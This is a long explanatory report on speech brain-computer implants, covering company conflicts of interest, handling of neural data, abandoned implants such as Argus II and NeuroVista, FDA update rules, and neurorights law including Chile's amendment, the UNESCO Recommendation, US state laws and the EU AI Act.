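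There are also good reasons not to label these replies as AI-assisted. People who speak normally send messages that their phones have half written and don't announce it. Users of communication aids already meet strangers who doubt that they understand what is going on, and a label could become an excuse to ignore them. The history of facilitated communication makes that more likely, since some listeners will remember that a machine or a helper once produced all the words.

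Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy question by text, some with suggested replies available. Using the suggestions made people's messages more positive, and their partners rated them as more cooperative. But people whose partners suspected them of using suggestions got worse ratings, whether or not they had used them. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments that people who admit using AI are trusted less than people who say nothing. Their cases involved people such as teachers and job applicants, and it is unclear whether listeners would be more lenient with someone who can't speak.

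Both sets of reasons matter, but they apply to different conversations. Smith's friend lost nothing by thinking that Smith had come up with the carrots, but a hospital taking consent for an operation needs to know which words came from the patient. The software could keep track of this without announcing it every time, for example by showing decoded and proposed words in different colours on the user's screen, which the user could choose to share. A listener on the phone can't see the colours, so the user would also need a quick way to say that the next sentence is entirely his own.

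## What implant companies gain, and what happened when two of them stopped

The company that writes the software decides whether a user's screen shows which words a chatbot proposed. The same company usually picks the chatbot, stores the recordings, decides when the decoder changes and pays for repairs. Its interests often match the user's, since both want a decoder that gets more words right. They are more likely to conflict over which chatbot is the default, what happens to the recordings, and who pays for support once a product stops making money.

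### Who owns the chatbot

Elon Musk is chief executive of both Neuralink and SpaceX, according to ABC News' *From rockets to brain implants* (2026). SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026, and according to Fortune (2026) it now also owns the social network X. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Musk holds 85% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Semafor. Although he runs both companies, Neuralink remains separate and private, so no single firm owns both the decoder and the chatbot.

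This may explain why Neuralink's prototype agent runs on Grok, but that is only an inference. Engineers with 72 hours to build something might have chosen Grok because they could phone its staff. But Neuralink has a reason to keep Grok as the default assistant even if a rival would serve Kenneth better, and it has published no comparison. Someone who needs a carer's help to install software is also less likely to replace a default.

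OpenAI, whose model drafts Mark's replies on the Synchron implant, announced on 15 January 2026 that it had invested in Merge Labs, a new BCI company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "in a personal capacity". OpenAI did not publish the terms, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at about $250 million, and TechInformed reports a valuation of roughly $850 million. Altman presumably holds shares in Merge Labs as well as running OpenAI.

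OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes BCIs as a way for "anyone" to interact with AI and doesn't mention paralysis. OpenAI says it will work with Merge on scientific AI models. It expects AI software to interpret a person's intent from "limited and noisy signals". That is a reasonable engineering plan for a device worn by healthy people, who won't want electrodes in their cortex. But the weaker the signal, the more of the message has to come from an AI model, which is the kind of product OpenAI sells.

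### What happens to the recordings

Recordings are valuable to companies because decoders improve with data. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) says her new employer, Conduit, is collecting "immense quantities" of brain data from outside the skull to train models that turn thoughts into text. Users also benefit when their data improve their own decoders, as Harrell's did. The company's interests diverge from the user's when it uses one person's recordings to build products for others, or keeps the recordings after that person has left.

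Implant companies' published privacy policies contain little about this. Paradromics' *Privacy Policy* (2026) and Synchron's *Privacy Policy* (2023) both exclude clinical trials, the source of the companies' implant recordings, and refer readers to trial protocols and consent forms. Blackrock Neurotech's *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers users of its website, and Precision Neuroscience's *Privacy Policy* covers its websites and online services. Neuralink promised people who joined its UK patient registry that it would delete their details within a month of a request, but that promise covers application forms, not brain signals.

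Paradromics' policy still gives some idea of what a commercial product might offer. It classes neural signals as sensitive and says the company will use them only as needed for its services, which include device development, unless the person opts in to more. The company may transfer personal information in a merger, sale or bankruptcy, with notice where the law requires it. It may respond to a deletion request by anonymising the data, and it does not treat de-identified data as personal information. Synchron's policy also allows a transfer if the business is sold. Both companies say they don't sell personal information.

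The exception for de-identified data could matter a great deal, because months of speech recordings contain what the person tried to say and may identify them even without a name. A blood test without a name is just a number that thousands of people share. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech* quotes Margot Hanley of Duke University, who warns that de-identification may fail as computing improves, and that data collected now could reveal stray thoughts in ten years. Mass General Research Institute's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* summarises a July 2026 paper in *Communications Medicine* that lists five gaps in the protection of implant data, including reliance on conventional de-identification and unclear ownership.

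Consent forms are seldom public, and the United States has no uniform standard for what they must contain about neural data. The problem affects university studies as well as company ones. J. Galen Buckwalter, who is paralysed, had 384 electrodes implanted in 2024 for a study at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). He told The Record that the form gave the university "carte blanche", and that he could not access his own recordings. He needed a researcher's help to make a song from the firing of his neurons. He also wants to give the data to a professor in Arizona who plans to build a virtual copy of him with a language model. Buckwalter and other implant users in the BCI Pioneers Coalition are drafting an addendum for consent forms. Caltech said that it was "evaluating the issue and the concerns expressed", and Buckwalter found the head of the study open to his suggestions.

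In interviews for *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, 13 of 16 patients and research participants supported giving neural data to companies, and 15 wanted their data to help others. Most had few worries as long as the recipients protected their privacy and used the data for research or care. If a company is sold, its new owner might not meet those conditions.

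Buyers of consumer headbands, which need no surgery or trial, can rely only on the company's published terms. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the documents of 30 such companies for the Neurorights Foundation, an American non-profit, and compared them with international privacy standards. Of the 30 companies, 29 had access to the user's neural data and set no meaningful limit on that access, and almost all could pass data to third parties. In April 2025 three US senators cited the review when they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the industry. The review covered what companies reserved the right to do, which may be more than they do.

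### Demonstrations and engagement

Companies choose what the public sees of their trials. Quartz reported in 2024 that Neuralink's first study did not have to appear in the government's public register because regulators had approved it as an early feasibility study, a small first test of a device. Participants in the UCSF speech trial agreed to the release of videos when they joined, according to *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*. Film of a person speaking again is evidence that a system can work, but it also gives the maker a reason to prefer fluent output. A decoder that relies more on its language model looks better on film than one that lets an odd but intended word through. No implant company is known to have set its decoder with an audience in mind.

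There is even less evidence about engagement, the time and activity a service gets from its users. Sankaran and Chiong worry that technology companies might use neural data for targeted advertising, as they have used other personal data. The day after announcing its investment in Merge, OpenAI said it would test advertising in ChatGPT, though nothing connects the two announcements. It also said the advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

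Bashkansky's forecast of life in 2027 gives a better idea of how engagement might grow. She imagines wearing a band that decodes her thoughts in ten-second pieces and automatically sends them to an AI agent. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a chart for it. She calls this optimistic, but it would also mean that a passing thought produced billable work without her confirmation.

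### Second Sight's retinal implants

The hardest conflict comes when support costs more than users bring in. Second Sight, a Californian company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensing cells of the eye. A camera on a pair of glasses sent pictures to a small computer worn on the body, which turned them into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light that could help them find a doorway or follow a painted line. The implant had no decoder, because it sent signals into the nervous system instead of reading them, but its users depended on the company's software as people with a decoder do.

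Second Sight dropped the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on Orion, an implant for the visual part of the brain, and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. In February 2022, Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that more than 350 people had a Second Sight implant that the company no longer properly supported.

Nobody switched the implants off, and many went on working, but users lost repairs, spare parts and the improvements they had expected. Ross Doerr learned that his promised software upgrades would not arrive. When his doctors later wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, they could not get the help they needed from the company. Jeroen Perk, in the Netherlands, broke his external computer and had no vision from the implant until he found a replacement. Barbara Campbell's implant had already failed in 2013, and she left it in her eye to avoid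 another operation.

Second Sight replied that it had cut its workforce because of the pandemic and could not provide as much support as before. In 2022 it merged with a drug-implant company to form Vivani Medical, which put the vision work into a subsidiary called Cortigent. Vivani announced in 2025 that it planned to make Cortigent independent. Cortigent's main project is Orion, so Argus users have no new version of their device.

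The proprietary parts made this worse. If another firm had been able to build the external computer, Perk could have bought a replacement. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) calls for more openness at every layer of a BCI, including common standards that let parts from different makers work together. Even with such standards, changing the implant itself would require surgery. Vance, in *The Merge*, writes that Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, was by definition getting the worst one the company would ever make.

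### NeuroVista and the woman who wanted to keep her implant

NeuroVista, a company in Seattle, tested a device that warned people with epilepsy of a coming seizure. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of the brain fed a unit in the chest, which sent the signals to a handheld receiver. The receiver showed a red light when a seizure was likely, a white light when the risk was moderate and a blue light when it was low. Mark Cook and colleagues published results from 15 people in Australia in 2013. By then the company had run out of money, and the participants had to have their implants removed.

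Rita Leggett, who had lived with severe epilepsy since childhood, did not want to give up her implant. Its warnings gave her time to take medicine or get somewhere safe, and she came to feel that the device was part of her. She and her husband tried to buy it, offering to remortgage their house. She was the last participant to have the implant removed. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Cook described her case in 2023, and Jessica Hamzelou reported it for *MIT Technology Review* the same year.

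One argument for removing the implant was safety. A battery can fail or a wound can become infected, and with no company left, nobody would have been responsible for either. Leggett might still have accepted that risk, as Campbell did with an implant in her eye that no longer worked. But the company could not sell her continued support, and owning the hardware would have been of little use without it.

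Trials like the one she joined are temporary, but *Mind the gap*, which examines ethics oversight of implant research, notes that volunteers may expect lasting benefit even from an early feasibility study. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch ethics committees, found that plans for care, continued access and removal after a trial vary widely, and that many consent forms give too little information about them.

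The recordings outlasted the implants, and in 2016 researchers put data from three of the participants into a public seizure-prediction contest, which helped other teams improve their methods. Cook co-founded Epiminder, whose implant records from beneath the scalp. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the implant in 2025. It monitors brain activity over long periods but does not replace the warning light that Leggett lost.

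### Who decides when a decoder changes

A speech decoder needs regular recalibration because brain signals drift. An update may also replace the network, the language model or the assistant. American rules for these changes depend on whether the device is in a trial or on sale.

| Situation | Who decides on a change | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | The research team or company | FDA approval for a significant change of design; notice within five working days for smaller ones; ethics board review if a change affects participants' rights or safety |
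| On sale, no advance plan | The maker | A new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| On sale, with an advance plan | The maker | FDA agreement beforehand to the planned changes and the way of testing them |
| Chatbot on another firm's servers | The chatbot's provider | Nothing specific, unless the chatbot counts as part of the medical device |

Congress created the advance plan, known as a predetermined change control plan, in December 2022. It contains a list of intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. A maker that stays within the plan can release an update without a new submission.

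The choice of test matters a great deal. Suppose a plan lets a company replace the language model whenever the new one makes no more errors on a fixed set of copied sentences. A model that was better at ordinary talk but worse at surnames could pass, and a user with an unusual surname would then find it harder to say his own name.

The device rules place duties on makers but don't give users a right to refuse an update or keep an old version. Under FDA guidance, the labelling should warn users that updates may change how the device performs. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, so whether a user can refuse one depends on how the maker delivers it. Trial participants can always leave the study, but the team has no duty to keep an earlier decoder running for those who stay.

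Refusing an update can also hurt the user. A decoder that never changed would gradually get worse as the brain signals drifted. If Harrell had refused updates, he would have kept the recalibration bug. After some of Arbaugh's electrode threads slipped out of his brain in 2024, Neuralink recovered his cursor control by changing the software. A user could sensibly accept recalibration and refuse a new language model, but only if the maker delivered the two separately.

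An implant company that uses an outside chatbot may not be able to offer that choice. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, and restored it for paying customers a few days later after users complained. An implant user whose suggested replies had come to sound like him over a year might lose that style overnight, and the implant company would have to ask its supplier to bring it back.

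### The case for commercial money

The case for companies is that implants won't reach ordinary patients without them. Sankaran and Chiong accept that further progress will need enormous investment. A university can implant a few people and send a researcher to their homes, but it can't run a factory or a repair service for thousands. Second Sight got its implant to more than 350 people. Dina (2026), in *'The brain can recover'*, reports that Precision Neuroscience raised $250 million in September, at a valuation The New York Times put at just over $1 billion.

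Sankaran and Chiong doubt, however, that enough people have lost their speech to repay such sums, which invites the suspicion that helping them is a cover for other plans. 凤凰网科技's *马斯克旗下脑机接口公司Neuralink估值增长四倍，达420亿美元* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that private share trades valued Neuralink at up to $42 billion. Musk has said he wants 20,000 people a year to have its implants by 2031. At ten times annual revenue, that valuation would require each of those implants to bring in about $210,000. The Argus II cost about $150,000, so the price per patient is not absurd.

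The number of patients is harder to explain. About 18,000 Americans injure their spinal cords each year, and many of them keep the use of their hands. To reach it, Neuralink would have to sell widely abroad, treat other conditions such as blindness, or sell to healthy people. The Record reports that it wants to implant a healthy person by 2030. This suggests that the company's present participants may become a small share of its customers, as Argus users did after Second Sight turned to Orion. It doesn't show that the company has neglected them.

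University trials also depend on commercial suppliers. The electrodes in Harrell's brain come from Blackrock Neurotech. In 2024 Tether, a company that issues a cryptocurrency, paid $200 million for a majority stake in Blackrock.

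## Cognitive liberty: the argument and the laws made in its name

When an implant company and its user want different things, the user can cite the consent form, the privacy policy and the rules for medical devices. Some lawyers and ethicists think people also need a right to cognitive liberty, meaning control over their own mental processes, free from intrusion and manipulation. Since 2021, Chile, several American states and UNESCO have adopted rules on brain activity or brain data that were partly influenced by this idea.

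Two American writers, Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia, developed the idea of cognitive liberty in the early 2000s. *On Neurorights* (2021) quotes Sententia's definition: "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". Sententia worried mainly about the state, and argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids it to manipulate citizens' minds by force. Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar, later defined the right to include both altering one's mental states with "neurotools" and refusing to do so. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed cognitive liberty as one of four new human rights, alongside mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Such proposed rights are called neurorights.

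The argument has three premises:

- People have a basic interest in governing their own minds.
- Neurotechnology threatens that interest.
- Existing rights leave part of it unprotected.

If all three hold, states have good reason to recognise a new right.

### The interest in governing one's own mind

Sententia called cognitive liberty "the necessary substrate for just about every other freedom". Bublitz similarly argued that the law can hardly describe a legal person without a mind that deliberates and acts for reasons. Someone who could not form their own opinions would gain little from a right to vote or to worship.

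Hardly anyone denies this interest, but critics object to treating it as a separate human right, because the term loses its force if every good thing becomes one. Ienca and Andorno acknowledge this danger, which lawyers call rights inflation, and cite tests for new rights by the legal scholar Philip Alston. Under these tests, a new right should protect a fundamental value, add something to existing law, be able to win wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties.

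They think cognitive liberty passes, partly because it underlies the other freedoms and so can't be reduced to them. That doesn't follow, because breathing also underlies every other freedom, and the right to life covers it without a separate right to breathe.

Precision is the harder test for a proposed right. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) applied this test to five rights proposed by the Neurorights Initiative, the campaign that became the Neurorights Foundation. One was a right to free will, under which people should have "ultimate control over their own decision making". Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether anyone has ultimate control, since every decision has causes outside the person. Parents, friends and advertisers also change people's minds, so a court would need a theory of which influences are wrong.

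Ienca and Andorno avoid much of this difficulty by defending only the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, which a judge could apply. But that right offers little to someone like Harrell, who asked for his implant and is not being coerced when his decoder prints the wrong word. Nor could an engineer use the definition to determine whether raising the language weight from 2 to 3.3 would violate his liberty.

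### Whether neurotechnology is a new kind of threat

Ienca and Andorno based this premise on experiments from the 2000s and 2010s. In one, researchers used brain scans to tell with 70% accuracy whether a volunteer was secretly planning to add or subtract two numbers. In another, a program identified 45 people with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to acronyms such as FBI and DVD. They also describe a marketing company that tested whether images shown too briefly for people to notice could change their preferences.

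They concede that interrogators, lie detectors, drugs and hypnosis threatened the mind long before brain scanners did. They claim that neurotechnology reaches the brain's processes more directly, accurately and selectively, which makes the difference one of degree.

Bublitz doubts that it justifies special treatment and calls the assumption that it does "neuroexceptionalism". Someone's phone location history or web searches may reveal more than a brain recording. In 2022 he guessed that another decade would pass before brain technologies raised widespread human rights concerns.

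That guess still looks reasonable for the general public, given how little language has been recovered from scalp recordings, but it came too late for people with electrodes in the cortex. Three years after he wrote, Kunz and colleagues were testing a password to keep inner speech off the screen.

Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University and the best-known American advocate of cognitive liberty, answers the charge of exceptionalism by proposing to protect data according to what people infer from it, whichever sensor it came from. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (2025) reports her view that any biometric data used to infer a mental state deserves more protection. This removes the arbitrary distinction between brain data and other biometric data, but it extends the right to data from smart watches and eye trackers, which raises the worry about rights inflation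 again.

She also argues that people who know others can observe their thoughts will start to censor them, according to the essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026). Researchers could begin to test this prediction by asking trial participants whether they avoid certain thoughts while the decoder is on.

All these threats involve someone reading or altering a mind against its owner's wishes. But a speech implant may also produce words its user did not mean, even though he wants it to decode his brain activity.

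### Whether existing rights already suffice

Most of the dispute concerns this premise. International law already protects the body from unwanted interference, and Articles 17 and 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect privacy and freedom of thought. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* (2026), the dominant view in the literature is that such rights already cover most foreseeable uses of neurotechnology.

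Bublitz gives the fullest case for that view. Drafters write human rights in general terms so that courts can apply them to things nobody foresaw, and courts reinterpret many treaties as conditions change. The 1890 essay that founded the modern American law of privacy already referred to a person's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions". He therefore argues that anyone who wants a new right should show where the existing ones fail, and he finds that the Neurorights Initiative did not do this. He asks the Initiative to stop lobbying, though he favours protecting minds and supplied the definition of cognitive liberty that Ienca and Andorno used.

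The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre adds a practical objection. Campaigning for new rights implies that the present ones don't apply, which companies could use to defend themselves against lawsuits brought under existing law.

Supporters reply to each of the existing rights in turn:

- **Bodily integrity.** A headset can affect a mind without injuring the body. But the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental as well as physical integrity, so this gap exists in some places and not in others.
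- **Freedom of thought.** Tech Policy Press' *Brain privacy rights are not enough* argues that the existing articles concern how people express their thoughts and leave thinking itself unprotected. That seems wrong as a reading of the Covenant. In 1993 the UN committee that monitors it stated that governments may limit the expression of beliefs in some circumstances but may never limit thought itself. Courts have seldom had to say what that protection means for a machine, however.
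- **Privacy.** Governments may override privacy for good reasons, such as investigating a crime, and some people want an absolute bar around the mind. Bublitz answers that the limits are the real question, and that a new name for the right won't settle them.

The Neurorights Foundation examined seven human rights treaties and concluded that they protect brain data too weakly. Blasi Casagran finds that European law strongly protects privacy and thought but has substantial gaps because its drafters did not have neurotechnology in mind. Ienca himself now says he is agnostic about whether to add new rights or reinterpret existing ones.

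Bublitz has the stronger argument about human rights treaties. But treaties mainly bind governments, and someone whose headset maker keeps his recordings needs an ordinary law he can use against a company. The debate has also included little discussion of freedom of expression, the right that a bad speech decoder threatens most directly.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021 Chile added a passage to Article 19 of its constitution, which lists basic rights. The passage requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. It also directs lawmakers to regulate the use of technology on people and, in particular, to protect what *Mental privacy* (2025) translates as "cerebral activity and the information drawn from it".

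After promoting the amendment as a senator, Guido Girardi bought an Insight, an EEG headset made by the American company Emotiv, and used it with the free version of the software. Emotiv kept his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without paying for a licence. He went to court, arguing that this put his brain data at risk. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

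An appeal court in Santiago rejected his claim, but on 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him. The judges held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use the recordings for research, even in anonymous form. They ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

The ruling shows that a Chilean court will apply the amendment to a private company. It is weaker evidence that Chile needed the amendment, because the judges also relied on the existing right to privacy and on an older law about research on human beings. Chilean judgments bind only the parties to a case, so Emotiv's other customers can cite the ruling as a precedent but are not covered by its order.

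The amendment leaves the detailed rules to a statute. A bill to supply them passed the Senate and then stalled in the lower house. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul approved a similar amendment in 2023, and legislators in Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay have introduced bills.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, and it took effect on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025). UN News (2025) describes it as guidance for national policies. It is not legally binding, so users cannot sue under it.

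A UNESCO guide lists eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance among the data it covers when someone uses them to infer a mental state. This broad scope follows Farahany's approach. Employers should use neurotechnology only with workers who have opted in, and consumer devices should have a simple way to opt out.

The clauses on manipulation cover more than data. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes at length from the text that negotiators agreed in May 2025. One clause rules out using neurotechnology for undue influence or manipulation, and extends that protection to "both the internal processing of thoughts and their external expression". Another covers nudging, which means influencing people's decisions, often without their awareness. It rejects nudging with neural data in political messages and advertising, and would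 allow it in healthcare only with consent, clear disclosure and a right to opt out. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* confirms that the adopted version restricts nudging and bans the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems.

UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) came close to naming the problem of decoded intentions when it defined neurotechnology as including tools that anticipate a person's "intentions (speech, motor)". The May 2025 passage that The Sociable printed drops the word "intentions" but keeps "(speech, motor)".

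### American state laws and the MIND Act

Four American states have added neural data to existing privacy laws.

| State | In force since | What the law covers | Main duty on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Neural data, as a type of biological data used or intended to identify someone | Get consent before processing |
| California | January 2025 | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but no inferences from other data | Let people limit some uses |
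| Montana | October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology, under the state's genetic privacy law | Get express consent, with separate consent for sharing and for new uses |
| Connecticut | July 2026 | Measurements of the central nervous system only | Get consent before processing |

What these laws protect depends on how they define neural data as well as on the duties they impose. On a strict reading of Colorado's law, a headset that measures concentration without identifying anyone falls outside the neural data rules. Connecticut's definition leaves out signals from nerves in the arm, which a wristband can use to control a computer. The eye-tracking data that showed when Harrell was probably asleep would not count as neural data in California, but it would count as data about his mental state under UNESCO's definition.

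Harrell's brain recordings would also fall outside these laws, because Colorado, California and Connecticut all exempt data from research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. The laws therefore do not protect most people who now have speech implants. Legislators in Alabama, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Illinois and Vermont were considering similar laws when *Mental privacy* appeared in 2025.

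Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the federal MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data, report on gaps in the law and recommend how Congress should fill them. The bill, which remains a proposal, lists "mind and behavior manipulation" among the risks but would give users no rights of their own.

### European rules

The European Union has no law specifically about brain data. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of health data and some other sensitive data. Bublitz thinks it already covers much brain data, and that lawmakers could add the word "neurodata" to the list in Article 9 if they found a gap. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata* reports that data protection authorities in the EU, Spain and the UK also consider such data clearly covered by data protection law. The GDPR also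 requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors about themselves corrected, a principle the neurorights debate seldom mentions.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if this leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's disability. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention "machine-brain interfaces" as a possible route for manipulation. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

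The Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't apply yet. When they do, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. But the organisation using the system chooses those people. A care home could appoint a nurse, who would then have the power to reverse what a resident's decoder printed, but the resident would not.

Implants must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a device to perform as its manufacturer intended. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) still identifies significant gaps in this body of law. It calls for extra safeguards for personal neural data and says people with neural prostheses should receive lifelong care, which Second Sight's users did not get.

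### A decoder that keeps secrets but changes words

Suppose a company sells speech implants to people who live in care homes. The decoder runs on a box beside the bed, which stores no recordings and sends none to the company. But the company has set the language model to favour contented-sounding sentences, because the care-home managers who recommend its product like them. A woman with ALS tries to say "I want to leave here". The synthesiser says "I want to live here" in her old voice, and her daughter, who was about to look for another place for her, decides not to.

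In a second version, the model does this because it learned from its training text that "live here" is the more common phrase, and nobody at the company intended it. The table applies each instrument to both versions and includes two older laws that are not about brains.

| Instrument | Force in December 2026 | Nearest clause | Deliberate steering | Unintended steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Binding | Respect for mental integrity | Possibly | Less likely |
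| UNESCO Recommendation | Advisory | No undue influence on the expression of thoughts | Yes, without a remedy | Doubtful |
| Four US state laws | Binding, with exemptions for research | Consent and limits on use | No | No |
| MIND Act | Proposed | A study of risks | No | No |
| GDPR | Binding | Accuracy of personal data | Only for written records | Only for written records |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Binding | Ban on harmful manipulation | Probably | Probably not |
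| Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Performance as the maker intended | Depends on the stated purpose | Depends on the stated purpose |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Binding | Ban on deceptive practices | If it contradicts the advertising | If it contradicts the advertising |
| UN disability convention | Binding on states that ratified it | Respect for a person's will and preferences | Yes, through the state | Yes, through the state |

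The American state laws do not help the woman because the company has complied with them. She agreed to the processing, and nobody has sold or shared her recordings. Since everything stays in the box, the company may not count as handling her data, in which case it would have no duty to provide access or correct errors. A company that fully protects recordings can therefore avoid most of the law on neural data, whatever its decoder prints.

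The GDPR has the same weakness, with one exception. If the care home writes in the woman's file that she wants to stay, she can demand a correction because the statement about her is inaccurate. She would first have to notice the error, then complain through the decoder that made it. The correction would change the file but not the language model.

The AI Act could cover the deliberate version even though the decoder hasn't changed the woman's decision to leave. It has deceived her daughter, who gave up the search. Article 5 covers a decision by one person that harms another, so the daughter can be the person manipulated and the mother the person harmed. A court would still have to find that the company's technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive and that the harm was significant. The unintended version would probably fail the purpose requirement.

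Under device law, much depends on what the manufacturer promised. If it registered the implant as turning attempted speech into text, a decoder's bias toward contented sentences is a defect, even if nobody intended it. The regulator has a weaker case if the manufacturer described a product that "helps users express themselves". Promises also matter in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that advertised faithful decoding and sold something else. In either case, an inspector who looked only at the word error rate might miss the bias.

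UNESCO's text comes closest to describing the deliberate version, because it mentions the expression of thoughts. Its clause on nudging would also require the company to tell the woman about the setting and let her refuse it, but she would first have to persuade her government to pass a law.

In Chile she could go to court at once, as Girardi did. She would have to argue that changing someone's words violates their mental integrity, and no court has ruled on that. The judges in Girardi's case could order a company to delete recordings. In her case there are none to delete, so she would need an order to change the decoder, which would be much harder for a judge to write and check.

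The most direct protection may be the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Article 12 requires support with legal decisions to respect the person's will and preferences and to be free of undue influence. Article 19 protects the right to choose where to live. Chile, the EU and all its members have ratified the convention, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention's obligations fall on governments, so the woman would still depend on national law against the company. *Mind, machine, and the law* (2026) proposes governing neurotechnology through this convention and the disability rights tradition behind it.

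In this example, laws about manipulation, faulty devices, deceptive advertising and disability help her more than laws about neural data. That supports Bublitz's advice to start from a concrete problem and repair ordinary law where it falls short. The example also suggests repairing the law for the unintended version, which is the more likely of the two and has the weakest remedies.

### Rules that could keep implants from people who need them

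Sankaran and Chiong note that the aids most people with severe speech loss now use produce fewer than 15 words a minute, a small fraction of conversational speed. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that slowing the development of implants would leave millions of patients without treatments that could change their lives, so declining to use them is not a neutral choice. Few of those millions could get a speech implant soon, whatever the law. But for someone whose ALS is advancing, a two-year delay may take up all the time in which an implant could have helped.

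A ban on steering could do the most damage if lawmakers wrote it too broadly. Every decoder with a language model biases its output somewhat toward likely English, but Moses and colleagues' decoder made more than twice as many errors without its language model. A rule against any influence on a user's expression would outlaw the feature that makes most of these systems usable, so a sensible rule has to distinguish a general bias toward likely English from a bias that serves someone else.

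Strict limits on data have a similar drawback. The Neurorights Initiative wanted strict regulation of the sale and transfer of neural data, and a paper connected with it compared such regulation to the ban on selling organs. Bublitz calls the comparison absurd, since a person who gives away a copy of a recording still has the recording. He sees no reason why a company shouldn't buy motor cortex data from willing customers to improve a game. The limits matter more for implants, because developers hope to train decoders on many people's recordings and so reduce the hours of calibration each new user faces.

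Consent rules can exclude people too. The UNESCO draft calls for consent that is prior, affirmative and repeated over time. The man who learned to spell by changing a tone gave his consent with eye movements before he lost them. A person who has already lost every movement could not do that, and might need the implant to agree to it. The draft allows a legal representative to decide in such cases, so the person isn't automatically refused the implant, but someone else makes the choice. Consent repeated through the decoder would raise the same doubts about approval as any other message from a completely locked-in person.

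Some proposals would restrict where in the brain a device may record. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* would limit commercial decoders to areas that produce movement, unless the patient agrees to broader recording. The exception matters for people with damage in those areas, whose decoders would have to read from elsewhere. The essay states that decoding from motor cortex leaves private thoughts untouched, but Kunz and colleagues found inner speech there. A patient might therefore mistakenly accept the limit as a guarantee of privacy.

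The European Institute of Bioethics' *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2026) asks the European Commission to apply the precautionary principle when it revises the device rules. The principle usually means holding a technology back until its makers can show that it is safe. That is easier to defend for a headband sold to healthy people than for an implant whose user could not otherwise speak, and a single rule for both would probably be too weak for the headband or too strict for the implant.

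Cognitive liberty is itself a reason to avoid excessive caution, because Bublitz defines it to include the freedom to use neurotechnology as well as the freedom to refuse it. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of Latin American reforms, keeps both freedoms. Ienca and Andorno set the first aside in 2017 to concentrate on coercion, and the state laws that followed protect people from companies that take their data. None of these laws gives a person who has lost her voice any claim to a device that would restore it.

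## Rules proposed for keeping the user in control

The laws on neural data don't cover what a decoder should do when it can't tell "leave" from "live". Since 2020, ethicists and engineers have made more specific proposals, which a company or laboratory could adopt without waiting for lawmakers.

### When a sentence is the user's own

Hannah Maslen and Stephen Rainey, ethicists at the University of Oxford, separate control, ownership and responsibility in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*. A user controls the output to the extent that she caused and shaped it. She owns a sentence if it represents her views, feelings or wishes. She is responsible for it if others can fairly blame or praise her for it, which depends on how much control she had and what she could foresee.

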